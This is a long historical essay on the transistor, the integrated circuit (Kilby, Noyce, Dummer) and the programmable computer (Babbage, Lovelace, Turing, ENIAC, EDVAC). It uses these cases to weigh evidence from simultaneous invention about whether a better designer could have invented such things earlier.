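Researchers at Purdue were close behind. Early in 1947 Ralph Bray, a student there, applied strong positive pulses to a metal point on germanium and found that the resistance around the point fell much further than theory predicted. The pulses were injecting holes into the germanium, but Bray did not have that explanation. In January 1948 his colleague Seymour Benzer told Brattain that someone should put a second point close to the first and measure the voltages around it. Brattain, who was keeping the transistor secret, agreed that it would be a very good experiment and walked away.

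Two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built a similar amplifier, the transistron, at a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris in 1948. Both had worked on semiconductor detectors for German radar, and they appear to have developed their device independently of Bell, which kept its own device secret until 30 June of that year. The two inventions came within months of each other, more than twenty years after Lilienfeld's first application, and both followed the wartime work on germanium. This suggests that the lack of good material had been a major obstacle, though two cases cannot show that it was the only one.

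### The junction transistor and the return of the field effect

Shockley had taken little part in the December experiments and was unhappy about it. On New Year's Eve, in a Chicago hotel room, he sketched a transistor with no metal points, made of alternating layers of p-type and n-type material. He had not yet thought of injecting charges into the middle layer, a crucial idea he added about three weeks later. A small positive voltage on a thin p-type layer between two n-type ones would let electrons cross it, and the number crossing would grow exponentially with the voltage.

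Building it required better crystals. Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell, believed that transistors needed single crystals, but Shockley thought growing them was a waste of resources. *The Transistor, Part 3* describes how Teal and the engineer John Little dipped a small seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly drew it out, so that the liquid froze onto it in the same crystal pattern. By spring 1949, injected charges survived for 100 microseconds or more in their crystals, compared with 10 or less in other samples, which gave the charges much more time to cross the middle layer. Within another year, Teal's team could grow all the transistor's layers by adding pellets of impurity to the melt. The device behaved as Shockley had predicted, and Bell announced it in July 1951.

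The point-contact transistor had been less reliable. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* reports that only 20 percent of the first ones worked, and that some responded on a test screen when an engineer waved a hand at them. The junction transistor replaced the delicate surface contacts with layers inside the crystal. Silicon took longer to master because it melts at a much higher temperature and picks up impurities from its container. But by May 1954 Teal, then at Texas Instruments, could show silicon transistors amplifying in hot oil.

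The field-effect transistor came last. Around 1959–60 John Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell, found that a thin layer of oxide on silicon suppressed most of the surface states. A field from an aluminium electrode could then pass through the oxide and control the current in the silicon below. Engineers call this device the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. It was slower than junction transistors but simpler to make, and it became the main type once manufacturers put many transistors on one chip.

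Its layers closely resemble those in Lilienfeld's 1928 patent, with a metal electrode, a thin oxide and a layer whose conductivity the field controls. The decisive difference was that few electrons get trapped at the boundary between silicon and its oxide. Hoddeson suggests that Bardeen and Brattain might have invented something similar if they had stayed with silicon, because its oxide would not have washed off. Bardeen later joked that their invention had delayed the field-effect transistor by several years. His former student Nick Holonyak replied that the field-effect transistor could not have been developed without the semiconductor work that the first transistor prompted.

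### What someone could have worked out in 1930

The strong form of the claim about imagining does not fit this history. Lilienfeld described a device about 22 years before Bell had a solid-state amplifier and some 35 years before anyone made his kind of transistor work well. He had no adequate theory of semiconductors, and his own explanation of the device was doubtful. The weaker form fits better, since Lilienfeld, Heil and Shockley all set out to replace the vacuum tube. Shockley probably arrived at the field effect without knowing of the earlier patents. Bell's lawyers found Lilienfeld's only when Shockley sought credit for the transistor, and they then left the field effect out of the patent application. Once the triode existed, it evidently wasn't hard to think of a solid-state version.

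A much better theorist might have worked out more of the missing theory by 1930, because physicists already had quantum mechanics and the later results came from calculation. The account of holes followed within a year. In 1932 Igor Tamm calculated that electrons could be bound at a crystal's surface. In the late 1930s Boris Davydov published a mathematical theory, which Bardeen had probably read, containing a clue to the flow of holes through the body of a crystal. A theorist with all these results in 1930 might have gone on to design the junction transistor. Shockley did design it on paper before anyone could grow the crystals, but he had just seen the point-contact transistor work and already knew of Ohl's junction, so his success is weaker evidence that theory alone would have been enough.

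Researchers had to learn other facts by measuring samples. A theorist could show that surface states might exist, but their number depends on the condition of a real surface, including its oxide and contamination. Shockley's prediction was more than 1,500 times too large, and even after Bardeen's correction the measured effect was 50 times too small. The low trapping under silicon's oxide would have been just as hard to predict. With enough computing power, someone might calculate some of these properties from the positions of the atoms, but would still have to find out which atoms a given sample contained.

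Even a good theory leaves practical problems, as Kaufman and colleagues found when they rebuilt the point-contact transistor for its 75th anniversary. They expected it to be easy, since they had modern instruments and could place the contacts as little as 10 micrometres apart, but their first device gave no gain. They had to relearn contact forming, a forgotten wartime technique that sends a short, strong pulse of current through the collector. Physicists still haven't fully verified why it helps. After trying several kinds of contact, they built a device with enough gain to drive a copy of Bardeen's musical demonstration circuit. It still fell short of the original, which they blamed on too much impurity in the germanium.

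It is harder to say how much of the delay was unavoidable. Purifying germanium took several years of work, which was well funded because of radar. In the 1930s tubes were improving so quickly that few engineers saw an urgent need to replace them. Someone who had worked out the theory in 1930 could have told chemists which elements to purify and why, and might have saved a good part of the next 17 years. But the chemists would still have had to make the samples, and the theorist would have had to wait for their measurements to know whether the design worked.

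## The integrated circuit and the evidence from simultaneous invention

The transistor got rid of the vacuum tube's heat and bulk, but assembly workers still had to connect the parts of a circuit one at a time. In the 1950s, they soldered the three leads of each transistor by hand, along with the leads of every diode, resistor (a part that limits current) and capacitor (a part that stores charge). Meanwhile, the number of parts kept rising. In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities*, Kilby (2000) counts 60 tubes on a naval destroyer built in 1937 and more than 3,200 on the destroyers of 1952.

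Failures mount quickly as a machine gains soldered joints. If one joint in 10,000 is faulty, and a single faulty joint stops the machine, the chance that every joint is sound is 0.9999 raised to the power of the number of joints. That is about 90 percent for 1,000 joints, 37 percent for 10,000 and less than 1 percent for 50,000. Sound joints also fail in use. Even if each one lasts a million hours on average (more than a century), a machine with 10,000 joints breaks down about every 100 hours, and one with 100,000 about every 10. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* reports that complex military equipment after the war sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. Engineers called the problem "the tyranny of numbers", according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Better transistors could not solve it, because every added part brought more connections.

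Many engineers agreed on the problem in the mid-1950s but disagreed about the solution. The American armed forces paid for several approaches at once. The Navy's Project Tinkertoy stacked the parts in tiers so that machines could assemble them. The Army's Micro-Module programme used small wafers of one standard size. The Navy also supported thin films, in which engineers deposited resistors, capacitors and wiring on a plate and attached the transistors separately. The Air Force wanted something more radical, which it called molecular electronics, in which the structure of a single piece of material would perform the functions of a whole circuit.

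### Dummer's solid block

Geoffrey Dummer, a reliability expert at Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, reasoned that fewer joints would mean fewer failures. At a conference in Washington on 7 May 1952, he suggested that the transistor might allow "electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires". Some layers of the block would conduct, others would insulate or amplify, and cutting out areas of the layers would connect these functions. Steber, who quotes the speech in a history for *Nuts and Volts*, says nobody then knew how to make such a block. A German engineer, Werner Jacobi, had conceived a narrower version in 1949, with five transistors on one piece of semiconductor. He meant it for hearing aids, but there is no report that anyone sold it.

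Dummer's establishment later paid the British company Plessey to try. Kilby dates the contract to 1956 and Steber to April 1957. In September 1957, Dummer and Plessey displayed a model showing how to make a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit, from silicon. The establishment was not convinced and let the contract lapse.

Kilby attributes Dummer's failure partly to the grown-junction process, which Gordon Teal's team had used at Bell to form a transistor's layers while pulling a crystal from the melt. The layers run right across the crystal, and the electrodes end up on different surfaces. This is fine for a transistor that will be cut out and wired up, but it leaves no realistic way to connect neighbouring transistors inside the block. Kilby thought Dummer had the right general idea but had "started too soon".

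Dummer needed diffusion, a process in which impurities soak into a hot semiconductor from its surface. With diffusion, engineers could form the thin layers of a transistor from one face of a slice and make hundreds of transistors on the slice together. Kilby learned about diffusion at a Bell symposium in January 1956.

### Kilby's circuit

Kilby joined Texas Instruments in May 1958. He had not yet earned any vacation, so he had the plant largely to himself when it shut down that summer. The company made semiconductors cheaply, and he wondered whether it could make everything in a circuit from them. Transistors and diodes were already made from them. A plain bar of silicon resists current, so it can serve as a resistor. A p–n junction stores some charge when the voltage across it runs in the blocking direction, so it can serve as a capacitor. Titanium nitride made better resistors and Teflon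 made better capacitors, but parts made of the same material can share a single piece of it. Kilby wrote this idea down on 24 July 1958, apparently without having heard of Dummer's speech.

Kilby's supervisor, Willis Adcock, doubted that a circuit made entirely of semiconductors would work. Kilby built one from separate pieces of silicon and demonstrated it on 28 August. He made the one-piece version from germanium because he had no silicon wafers. Texas Instruments had already diffused transistors into the germanium and added contacts, and he chose a circuit that could use those contacts where they were. Technicians cut the wafers into bars and masked parts of them by hand with black wax before etching. On 12 September the first bar oscillated at about 1.3 million cycles per second. Kilby needed no new material or physical effect, and he later told the Los Angeles Times that his circuit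 "didn't have much new physics in it".

Gold wires still joined the parts on the bar, and someone had to attach each one. According to IEEE Spectrum, the design in Kilby's February 1959 patent application was unworkable because its wires arched above the surface. Kilby seems to have recognised the weakness, since he added a note that gold laid on a film of silicon oxide could make the connections instead.

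### Noyce's version and the planar process

The better solution came from Fairchild Semiconductor, a small Californian company, where Jean Hoerni was working on a different problem. Fairchild made mesa transistors, whose p–n junctions lay exposed at the edges of a plateau, and dust often ruined the transistors. In 1958 Hoerni proposed keeping the surface flat and leaving the junctions buried under a protective layer of silicon dioxide. The resulting planar transistor leaked much less current, had all its contacts on one face, and was already covered with an excellent insulator.

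Robert Noyce, who ran research at Fairchild, saw that this also made it possible to connect transistors on the slice where they were made. Fairchild was making hundreds of transistors on a slice, cutting them apart and attaching leads to each, and customers then wired them together. In his notebook on 23 January 1959, Noyce proposed leaving them in place and connecting them with metal evaporated onto the oxide. The metal would touch the silicon only through holes etched in the oxide, so a metal strip could cross other parts of the circuit without short-circuiting them.

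Noyce also had to stop current leaking between transistors through the silicon they shared. His answer was to build two p–n junctions, facing opposite ways, between each pair, so that one of them blocks the current whichever direction the voltage is applied. Kurt Lehovec, at Sprague Electric in Massachusetts, thought of isolating transistors with junctions at about the same time and applied for a patent on 22 April 1959. He later said the idea had not taken much development because everyone knew a junction could block current.

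Manufacturers could make Noyce's circuit in quantity because one layer of metal, shaped by a photographic pattern, formed all the connections on a slice at once. A circuit with 1,000 connections took no more steps than one with ten. Workers no longer risked an error at each joint inside the circuit, although they still had to attach leads to the finished chip.

Critics made a similar calculation about transistors. Kilby recalls that fewer than 10 percent of the transistors made at the time worked, so if faults were independent, a chip with ten transistors would work less than once in 10 billion attempts. Faults cluster, because one speck of dust or one bad batch can spoil many neighbouring transistors while leaving other areas sound, but low yields were still a real difficulty and early chips were expensive. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the US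 government bought every chip sold in 1962, worth $4 million in total, mainly for missile and spacecraft computers. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 percent of a $312 million market. Manufacturers had learned to make chips more cheaply by filling orders for the government, which would pay almost any price for small size and reliability.

### The Intel 4004

In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom hired Intel, which Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore had founded the year before, to make chips for a new line of calculators. Busicom's engineers had planned a large set of specialised chips. Ted Hoff at Intel suggested a smaller set built around one general-purpose processor, which would take its instructions from a memory chip. The same processor could then do other jobs with different instructions.

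Federico Faggin, who led the design, relied on the silicon-gate process he had helped develop at Fairchild. Earlier MOS transistors had a control electrode, or gate, made of aluminium. Aluminium melts at the temperatures used for diffusion, so engineers had to add the gate last and leave overlaps in case it was misaligned. A silicon gate survives the heat, so engineers can put it down first and use it as a stencil for the regions on either side, which then line up with it automatically. This made the transistors smaller and faster, and let Intel fit about 2,300 of them on the 4004, the processor it released in November 1971. The 4004, which a calculator company had paid Intel to develop, combined the MOS transistor, the planar process, the silicon gate and the existing idea of a stored-program computer.

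### Lists of simultaneous inventions

Noyce said that if Fairchild had not invented the integrated circuit, someone else would have done so very soon. Sociologists have long collected cases that seem to support this view. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Six men, for example, each claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes the two sociologists' question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

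The sociologist Robert Merton extended the list to 261 cases in 1961, by the count in Potter (2025), *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton also pointed out that people had been rediscovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The requirement for enough investigators makes his position more moderate than the claim that existing components are enough to produce an invention.

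In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) applies the argument to patents. He maintains that several teams working independently produced almost every important invention at roughly the same time. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph at so nearly the same time that none of them could have copied the others. Lemley argues that this happens because inventors respond to the same demand and the same newly cheap materials, and because the laws of physics allow only certain designs. He adds that the thirteenth step of a long process will probably come soon after the twelfth, whereas a flash of genius could come at any time.

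These cases suggest that components matter more than individuals. Suppose four teams could each invent something, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of succeeding. The average wait is then about 2.5 years, and if one team disappears, it rises only to about 3.3 years. But until the necessary components exist, each team's chance is zero, and adding more teams of the same kind doesn't help. If invention works roughly this way, its date depends largely on when the last component arrives.

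### Whether the inventions were the same

*Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a post on the patent blog IPBiz, argues that Lemley wrongly assumes that simultaneous inventors had the same invention and were therefore interchangeable. Whether the integrated circuit had two inventors or only Noyce depends on how broadly the invention is described. Kilby and Noyce both put a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor, but Kilby built a bar with loose wires and Noyce designed something a factory could produce. Their companies fought for years over whether Kilby's phrase about gold "laid down" on the oxide meant the same as Noyce's metal "adherent" to it. An appeal court decided in Noyce's favour in 1969, after the companies had agreed to share their licences.

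It is also uncertain whether the two men worked independently. Moore recalled that Noyce first discussed his ideas with colleagues at a meeting he called after Fairchild heard of Texas Instruments' coming announcement. Noyce's notebook entry came about six weeks before that announcement, and historians are unsure of the exact order of events. If Noyce was reacting to a rumour, he still had to work out the details himself, but he would have known that a rival thought the goal was within reach.

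Other familiar cases have similar problems. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), accuse Lemley of getting the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Potter does not count Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber as a separate invention, because Hancock apparently began work only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

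Defenders can reply that two designs need only do the same job. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different kinds of steam turbine, in 1882 and 1884 respectively. If one of them had never lived, the other's turbine would still have existed, and engineers could have improved it. In that respect, the differences between designs make the general result less dependent on any individual. The details depend more on who the inventor is, and they can matter a great deal commercially, as the difference between Kilby's wires and Noyce's metal strips did.

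### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous inventions doesn't show how many inventions had only one inventor. Potter tried to correct for this by starting from a list of about 190 historically important inventions between 1800 and 1970 and looking for rivals to each. He found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases, or 55 percent. These include serious attempts that failed and plausible descriptions that nobody built, such as Julius Lilienfeld's transistor patent. Only 72 cases, or 38 percent, had more than one success or near-success. This is a high rate but well short of Lemley's "almost all". Potter admits that many of his classifications were matters of judgement.

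Ordinary discoveries have far fewer duplicates. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 percent of projects would eventually be scooped. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9 percent. Clancy estimates that if the original researcher gave up, and the chance of someone else publishing the result were 2 to 3 percent each year, there would be a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody published it within 20 years. For an important problem that attracts more people, he suggests an annual chance of 10 percent, which reduces the chance that nobody publishes within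 20 years to 12 percent.

Merton's condition about attention helps explain the difference. People compete to solve problems that look important, so inventions like the light bulb have many inventors. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of this kind and still has a high rate of duplicates. But he did not separate them from the rest, so his figures don't show how often they were duplicated.

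### How much chance can explain

Chance alone can produce many simultaneous inventions. Imagine 1,000 researchers and 1,000 problems, all solvable with existing parts. Each researcher picks one problem at random and solves it. On average, 368 problems get no researcher, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. About 42 percent of the solved problems have more than one inventor, even though all the problems were equally ready to be solved and more than a third went unsolved. So a rate like Potter's 38 percent is not, by itself, evidence that those inventions were inevitable.

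Supporters of the inference can point out that the model assumes every problem is already solvable, so it cannot explain why nobody solved them a century earlier. If two people each invented something at a random time in the same century, their inventions would come within a year of each other only about 2 percent of the time. Yet Bell and Gray filed on the same day, and Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built their transistron within months of Bell Labs' transistor. It is reasonable to suspect that in each case something had recently become available to all the inventors.

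But publication weakens this argument by preventing late duplicates. As Clancy notes, someone who could repeat a discovery will usually hear about it first and work on something else. The lists therefore contain mostly inventions made at nearly the same time, whether or not they could have come much earlier. The telegraph is an exception. Francisco Salvá proposed one based on Alessandro Volta's battery in 1804, and Morse began work in 1832, apparently without knowing of such earlier efforts. The general idea had been available for nearly 30 years. According to Lemley, though, Morse's version worked over long distances because it used Joseph Henry's powerful electromagnets, so Morse had a component that Salvá lacked.

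Another test comes from periods when scientists could not read one another's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. If discoveries depended only on having the right components, the two groups should have kept finding much the same things. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians made progress in areas that Americans had largely neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Mathematicians need little equipment, so this evidence may not carry over fully to electronics, but it shows that people can neglect an idea within their reach for decades.

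Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that human inventors can often replace one another, at least on problems many of them consider important. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about limits, because everyone on the lists was human and most had similar training.

In the model of four teams, one team working alone would need ten years on average once the components existed, and a designer 100 times as effective would need about five weeks. Before the components existed, the designer would have no chance of making the invention either, unless the designer could make the missing components too.

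A better designer might have saved most of the three years between the Bell symposium on diffusion and Noyce's notebook entry on the integrated circuit, because much of what was still missing was a set of ideas, such as leaving the oxide in place, running metal over it and using junctions as barriers. In 1952 Dummer lacked the diffusion process as well as these ideas. Someone cleverer might have seen the need for it, but would still have had to find out in a laboratory which impurities to use, how hot to make the furnace and how long to wait.

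## The programmable computer: Babbage, Turing and the stored program

Of all the cases in electronics and computing, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about imagining. Robert Noyce had working transistors when he designed the integrated circuit, and Julius Lilienfeld had the triode to imitate, but Babbage, an English mathematician, had no computer to improve on when he started designing one in 1833. The Engine was to be a general-purpose machine that followed a program, and nobody finished a machine of that kind until 1941.

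### From the Difference Engine to the Analytical Engine

Babbage began with a practical problem, the many mistakes in the printed mathematical tables that navigators, bankers and engineers relied on. In France, Gaspard de Prony had organised the making of tables like a factory. Mathematicians chose a polynomial that approximated the function they wanted, and workers who knew only basic arithmetic did the rest by the method of differences, without having to multiply. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences grow by 2 each time. The next difference is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36.

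Babbage's Difference Engine used gears to do the workers' part of the calculation. Each column of the table had its own accumulator, a stack of toothed wheels that held a number and could add another to it. Rojas (2023) traces the next steps through Babbage's surviving drawings in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*. Babbage realised that if he fed the result from the last column back into the first, the machine could calculate functions more complicated than polynomials. He called this "the machine that eats its own tail", and his early plans arranged the parts in a circle.

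But every accumulator needed its own mechanism for carrying tens, so a machine with many of them would be slow and expensive. To save on carrying mechanisms, Babbage held numbers in plain columns of wheels, which he called the store, and put the arithmetic in a shared unit, the mill. Modern computers separate memory from processor in much the same way.

He also borrowed the means of control. At first he planned to use rotating barrels studded with pins, as in a music box, and the operator would have moved the pins for each new calculation. Around 1836 he switched to punched cards, which weavers already used in Jacquard looms to specify patterns. One string of cards selected the operation the mill would perform, another selected the numbers the store would send, and a third supplied new numbers. The barrels stayed inside the machine, where they broke each operation into small movements. To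 multiply 32 by 16, the mill would first prepare the multiples of 32 from 1 to 9, then take 6 × 32 = 192 and add 1 × 32 shifted one place (320) to get 512.

The cards also allowed for conditional operation, in which a result the machine has just calculated determines its next step. Rojas notes that it is uncertain whether the machine could jump both backwards and forwards through its cards. In a later paper, *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* (2024), he shows that the engine was in theory as universal as today's computers. Babbage's instructions had no way to fetch a number from a place in the store that the engine had itself calculated, so the proof has the engine simulate this operation. The result doesn't show that Babbage knew how general his machine was.

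### Lovelace's notes

Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published a description of the Analytical Engine in 1842, after Babbage had lectured on it in Turin. Ada Lovelace's English translation, with long notes she added, appeared in 1843. In a footnote to the *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, she rejected Menabrea's assumption that the Analytical Engine had grown out of the Difference Engine. She pointed out that the Difference Engine needed more machinery for every extra order of differences, whereas the same Analytical Engine could handle 7 orders or 100,000. She was right that the two machines worked on different principles, but Babbage's drawings suggest that he found the second principle while altering a machine based on the first.

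Lovelace described how the engine could repeat a cycle of operations, and how one cycle could contain others, as loops do in modern programs. Her longest example was a table of the steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. Babbage had already written some two dozen programs between 1836 and 1840, though many people call the Bernoulli table the first computer program. He also recalled doing the algebra for the table, and said that Lovelace sent it back after finding "a grave mistake". Rojas thinks Babbage probably wrote the program as well.

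Her more original contribution was to explain what such a machine might be for. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* quotes her as saying that the engine could "combine together general symbols" and so had little in common with mere calculating machines. If the wheels could stand for things other than quantities, the engine could work on those too, and she suggested that it might compose music. Nobody had built such a machine, and it would be about a century before anyone could try these uses.

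### Why Babbage did not build it

Doron Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, led a project to test the common explanation that Victorian workshops could not make parts accurately enough. His team built Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler calculator that Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849. Swade reports in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993) that his colleagues first measured parts that Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had made for the earlier Difference Engine. Clement could repeat a dimension to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. The museum used modern machine tools but aimed for no more precision than Babbage could have obtained. In November 1991 the three-ton calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, completed its first full calculation without an error.

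Accounts of the first engine suggest that it failed because of problems with money and management instead. Clement had made about 12,000 of its 25,000 parts when he and Babbage fell out in 1833 over the cost of moving the workshop. The British government had by then spent most of the eventual £17,470, at a time when a steam locomotive cost £784. Babbage also made the project hard to fund because he kept improving his designs. The government withdrew in 1842, partly because George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called the engine "worthless". After seeing this project fail, Babbage never seriously tried to build a full-size Analytical Engine.

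Demand was probably weak too. Two Swedes, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, read about Babbage's work and completed a rougher difference engine in 1843, with a wooden frame and parts made on a primitive lathe. It worked, but the improved engines that followed had only two buyers. If hardly anyone wanted a cheap machine for making tables, few would have paid for a much larger one that could do any calculation.

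The reconstruction is good evidence that limited manufacturing precision was not what stopped Babbage from building a difference engine. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* attributes his failure as much to politics, economics and personalities as to technology. But the reconstructed engine performs one fixed task, with no punched cards, no mill and no way to choose between steps. The Analytical Engine would have been far bigger. *Digitality as a "longue durée" historical phenomenon* (2024) gives its store a capacity of up to 1,000 numbers of 40 digits, or 40,000 wheels for storage alone.

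Even the smaller machine was hard to get working. Babbage's drawings left out a way to lock the wheels once the operator had set them, and included a carrying mechanism that could not work. Swade's team corrected these mistakes with methods Babbage could have used, but the finished engine still jammed for months. Parts made with computer-controlled machine tools were not interchangeable, so the engineers had to adjust them by hand. A machine with many times more parts would have had more such faults, and nobody has shown that Victorian engineers could have found and fixed them all. A project to build the Analytical Engine began in 2010 and was still under way in 2023.

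### Turing's universal machine

Alan Turing approached the subject from mathematical logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether a general procedure could determine if any given formula in a certain system of logic was provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing needed an exact definition of a procedure. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) based his definition on a person calculating with pencil and paper, who was then called a "computer". Such a person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, has a limited number of states of mind, and changes one symbol at a time. Turing also imagined a clerk who does a single step at each sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note takes the place of the state of mind, and a machine can follow it.

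Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, for ever, on every other square of a paper tape. It has four internal states. In state 1 it prints 0, moves one square right and enters state 2. In state 2 it only moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4, and in state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. Turing wrote each of these rules as a string of letters. State 1 is DA, state 2 is DAA, a blank square is D, the digit 0 is DC and a move right is R. The first rule (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, enter state 2) therefore becomes DADDCRDAA. The four rules together make a short text that fits on a tape. The universal machine uses fixed rules to read such texts. It keeps a record on its tape of the described machine's state and symbols, searches the text for the rule that applies, updates the record and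 repeats. To make it do another machine's work, one only has to give it another text.

Turing then proved that no machine can always determine from a machine's description whether that machine will ever print a 0. He used this to show that the general procedure Hilbert sought does not exist. The American logician Alonzo Church had just reached the same conclusion using a very different definition of computability, another case of simultaneous discovery. Turing's coding also had a precedent, since Kurt Gödel had represented logical formulas as numbers in 1931. Turing had no existing computer to work from, but he could draw on recent logic and the familiar office work of calculating by hand.

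### Relays and Shannon's algebra

An electromagnetic relay is a switch that opens or closes when current flows through a coil. Telegraph companies used relays in the nineteenth century, and automatic telephone exchanges later used them in large numbers. Current flows through two switches placed one after the other on a wire only when both are closed, and through two switches on parallel branches when either is closed. These arrangements correspond to "and" and "or" in the algebra of logic that George Boole published by 1854.

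Claude Shannon, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out this correspondence in a master's thesis he submitted in August 1937. According to Inventaire's entry for *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, he showed that engineers could use the algebra to simplify relay circuits and use relay circuits to solve problems in the algebra. Such circuits can also do arithmetic. When a machine adds two binary digits, it writes down 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and carries 1 if both are. "And", "or" and "not" can express both conditions, so a few relays can do the addition.

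The thesis affected engineers less than its reputation suggests. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, finds that others were working on similar theories, and that engineers could use the algebra in only a few situations, together with other techniques and their own experience.

Konrad Zuse had a relay computer working in Berlin in 1941, and others built them at Bell Labs and Harvard around the same time. Haigh (2014) says in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* that the inventors of these early machines often did not know of one another. Several of the machines read their instructions one at a time from paper tape, much as Babbage's engine would have read them from cards.

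### ENIAC and the stored program

Vacuum tubes can also act as switches, because a negative enough voltage on the grid cuts off the current. Because they have no moving parts, they switch thousands of times faster than relays. Between 1943 and 1945 a team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, with almost 18,000 tubes. It could do about 5,000 additions a second.

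No tape reader could supply instructions fast enough to match that speed, so ENIAC's operators instead set up each problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, which could take days. ENIAC could also store very few numbers, because each digit took several tubes.

The team was already planning a successor, EDVAC, and in 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described its design in an unfinished report. He proposed an electronic binary machine with a much larger memory, which would store instructions in the same numbered cells as data. The machine could then read instructions as fast as numbers, and it could also change the instructions. For example, a program could add up 1,000 numbers with a single add instruction. The instruction would start by adding the contents of cell 500, and after each addition the program would raise the 500 by one and repeat the instruction. A machine that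 reads instructions from a fixed tape needs either some other way to move on to the next number or 1,000 separate instructions.

Historians still disagree about how much of this was von Neumann's own work and how much came from J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly and the rest of the ENIAC team. The design needed less hardware than ENIAC's. Haigh notes that ENIAC's immediate successors had only 1,000 or 2,000 tubes but could handle logically more complex problems.

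### Memories from radar

EDVAC's design depended on a large, fast and cheap memory, and Haigh considers such memory the main factor in whether a computer project of the late 1940s succeeded. Eckert proposed the mercury delay line, which he knew from wartime radar. Radar engineers used it to remove the echoes of hills and buildings from their screens. They delayed each set of echoes until the next one arrived and subtracted one from the other, leaving only moving objects.

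In a delay line, an electrical pulse makes a crystal vibrate at one end of a tube of mercury. The vibration travels through the mercury as sound, at about 1,450 metres a second, and a second crystal turns it back into an electrical pulse. A tube 1.45 metres long therefore delays a pulse by a thousandth of a second. If the machine sends a million digits a second, with a pulse for 1 and a gap for 0, the tube holds 1,000 digits. An amplifier restores the pulses as they come out and sends them back to the start, so the digits last as long as the power is on. The drawback is that the machine has to wait for a digit to reach the end of the tube before reading it.

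Frederic Williams, a British radar engineer, stored digits in the cathode-ray tube from a radar display. Its electron beam leaves a small patch of charge wherever it strikes the screen, and different patterns of charge can represent 0 and 1. When the beam returns to a spot, a metal plate on the outside of the glass picks up a signal that depends on the charge there. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the circuit has to keep reading the digits and rewriting them. But the beam can go straight to any spot, which avoids the wait of a delay line.

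Williams, Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill built a small computer at the University of Manchester, largely to test whether this memory worked in practice. It held 32 words of 32 binary digits, and the only arithmetic it could do was to subtract and to change a number's sign. On 21 June 1948 it became the first machine of its kind to run a program from its own electronic memory. The program looked for the largest factor of 262,144 (other than the number itself) by trying every smaller number in turn. It found 131,072 after 52 minutes.

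### What the builders knew

Babbage had little direct influence on these machines. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard relay computer, admired him. But Aiken's machine at first lacked the conditional jumps that Babbage had planned a century earlier, so Aiken had probably not studied the designs closely. Turing named his postwar computer design the Automatic Computing Engine in tribute to Babbage, but by then he was working from the EDVAC report.

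Turing's influence is harder to judge. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost, 2013) that the stored-program computer was fundamentally Turing's idea and that von Neumann explained how to make it electronic. Stanley Frankel, a physicist who had worked with von Neumann, recalled decades later that von Neumann gave Turing the credit. Haigh replies that the EDVAC report would have been the same, except perhaps in its notation, if Turing had never written his paper. He points out that several tape-controlled machines already existed, that von Neumann knew them well, and that Turing's machine took its instructions from a tape.

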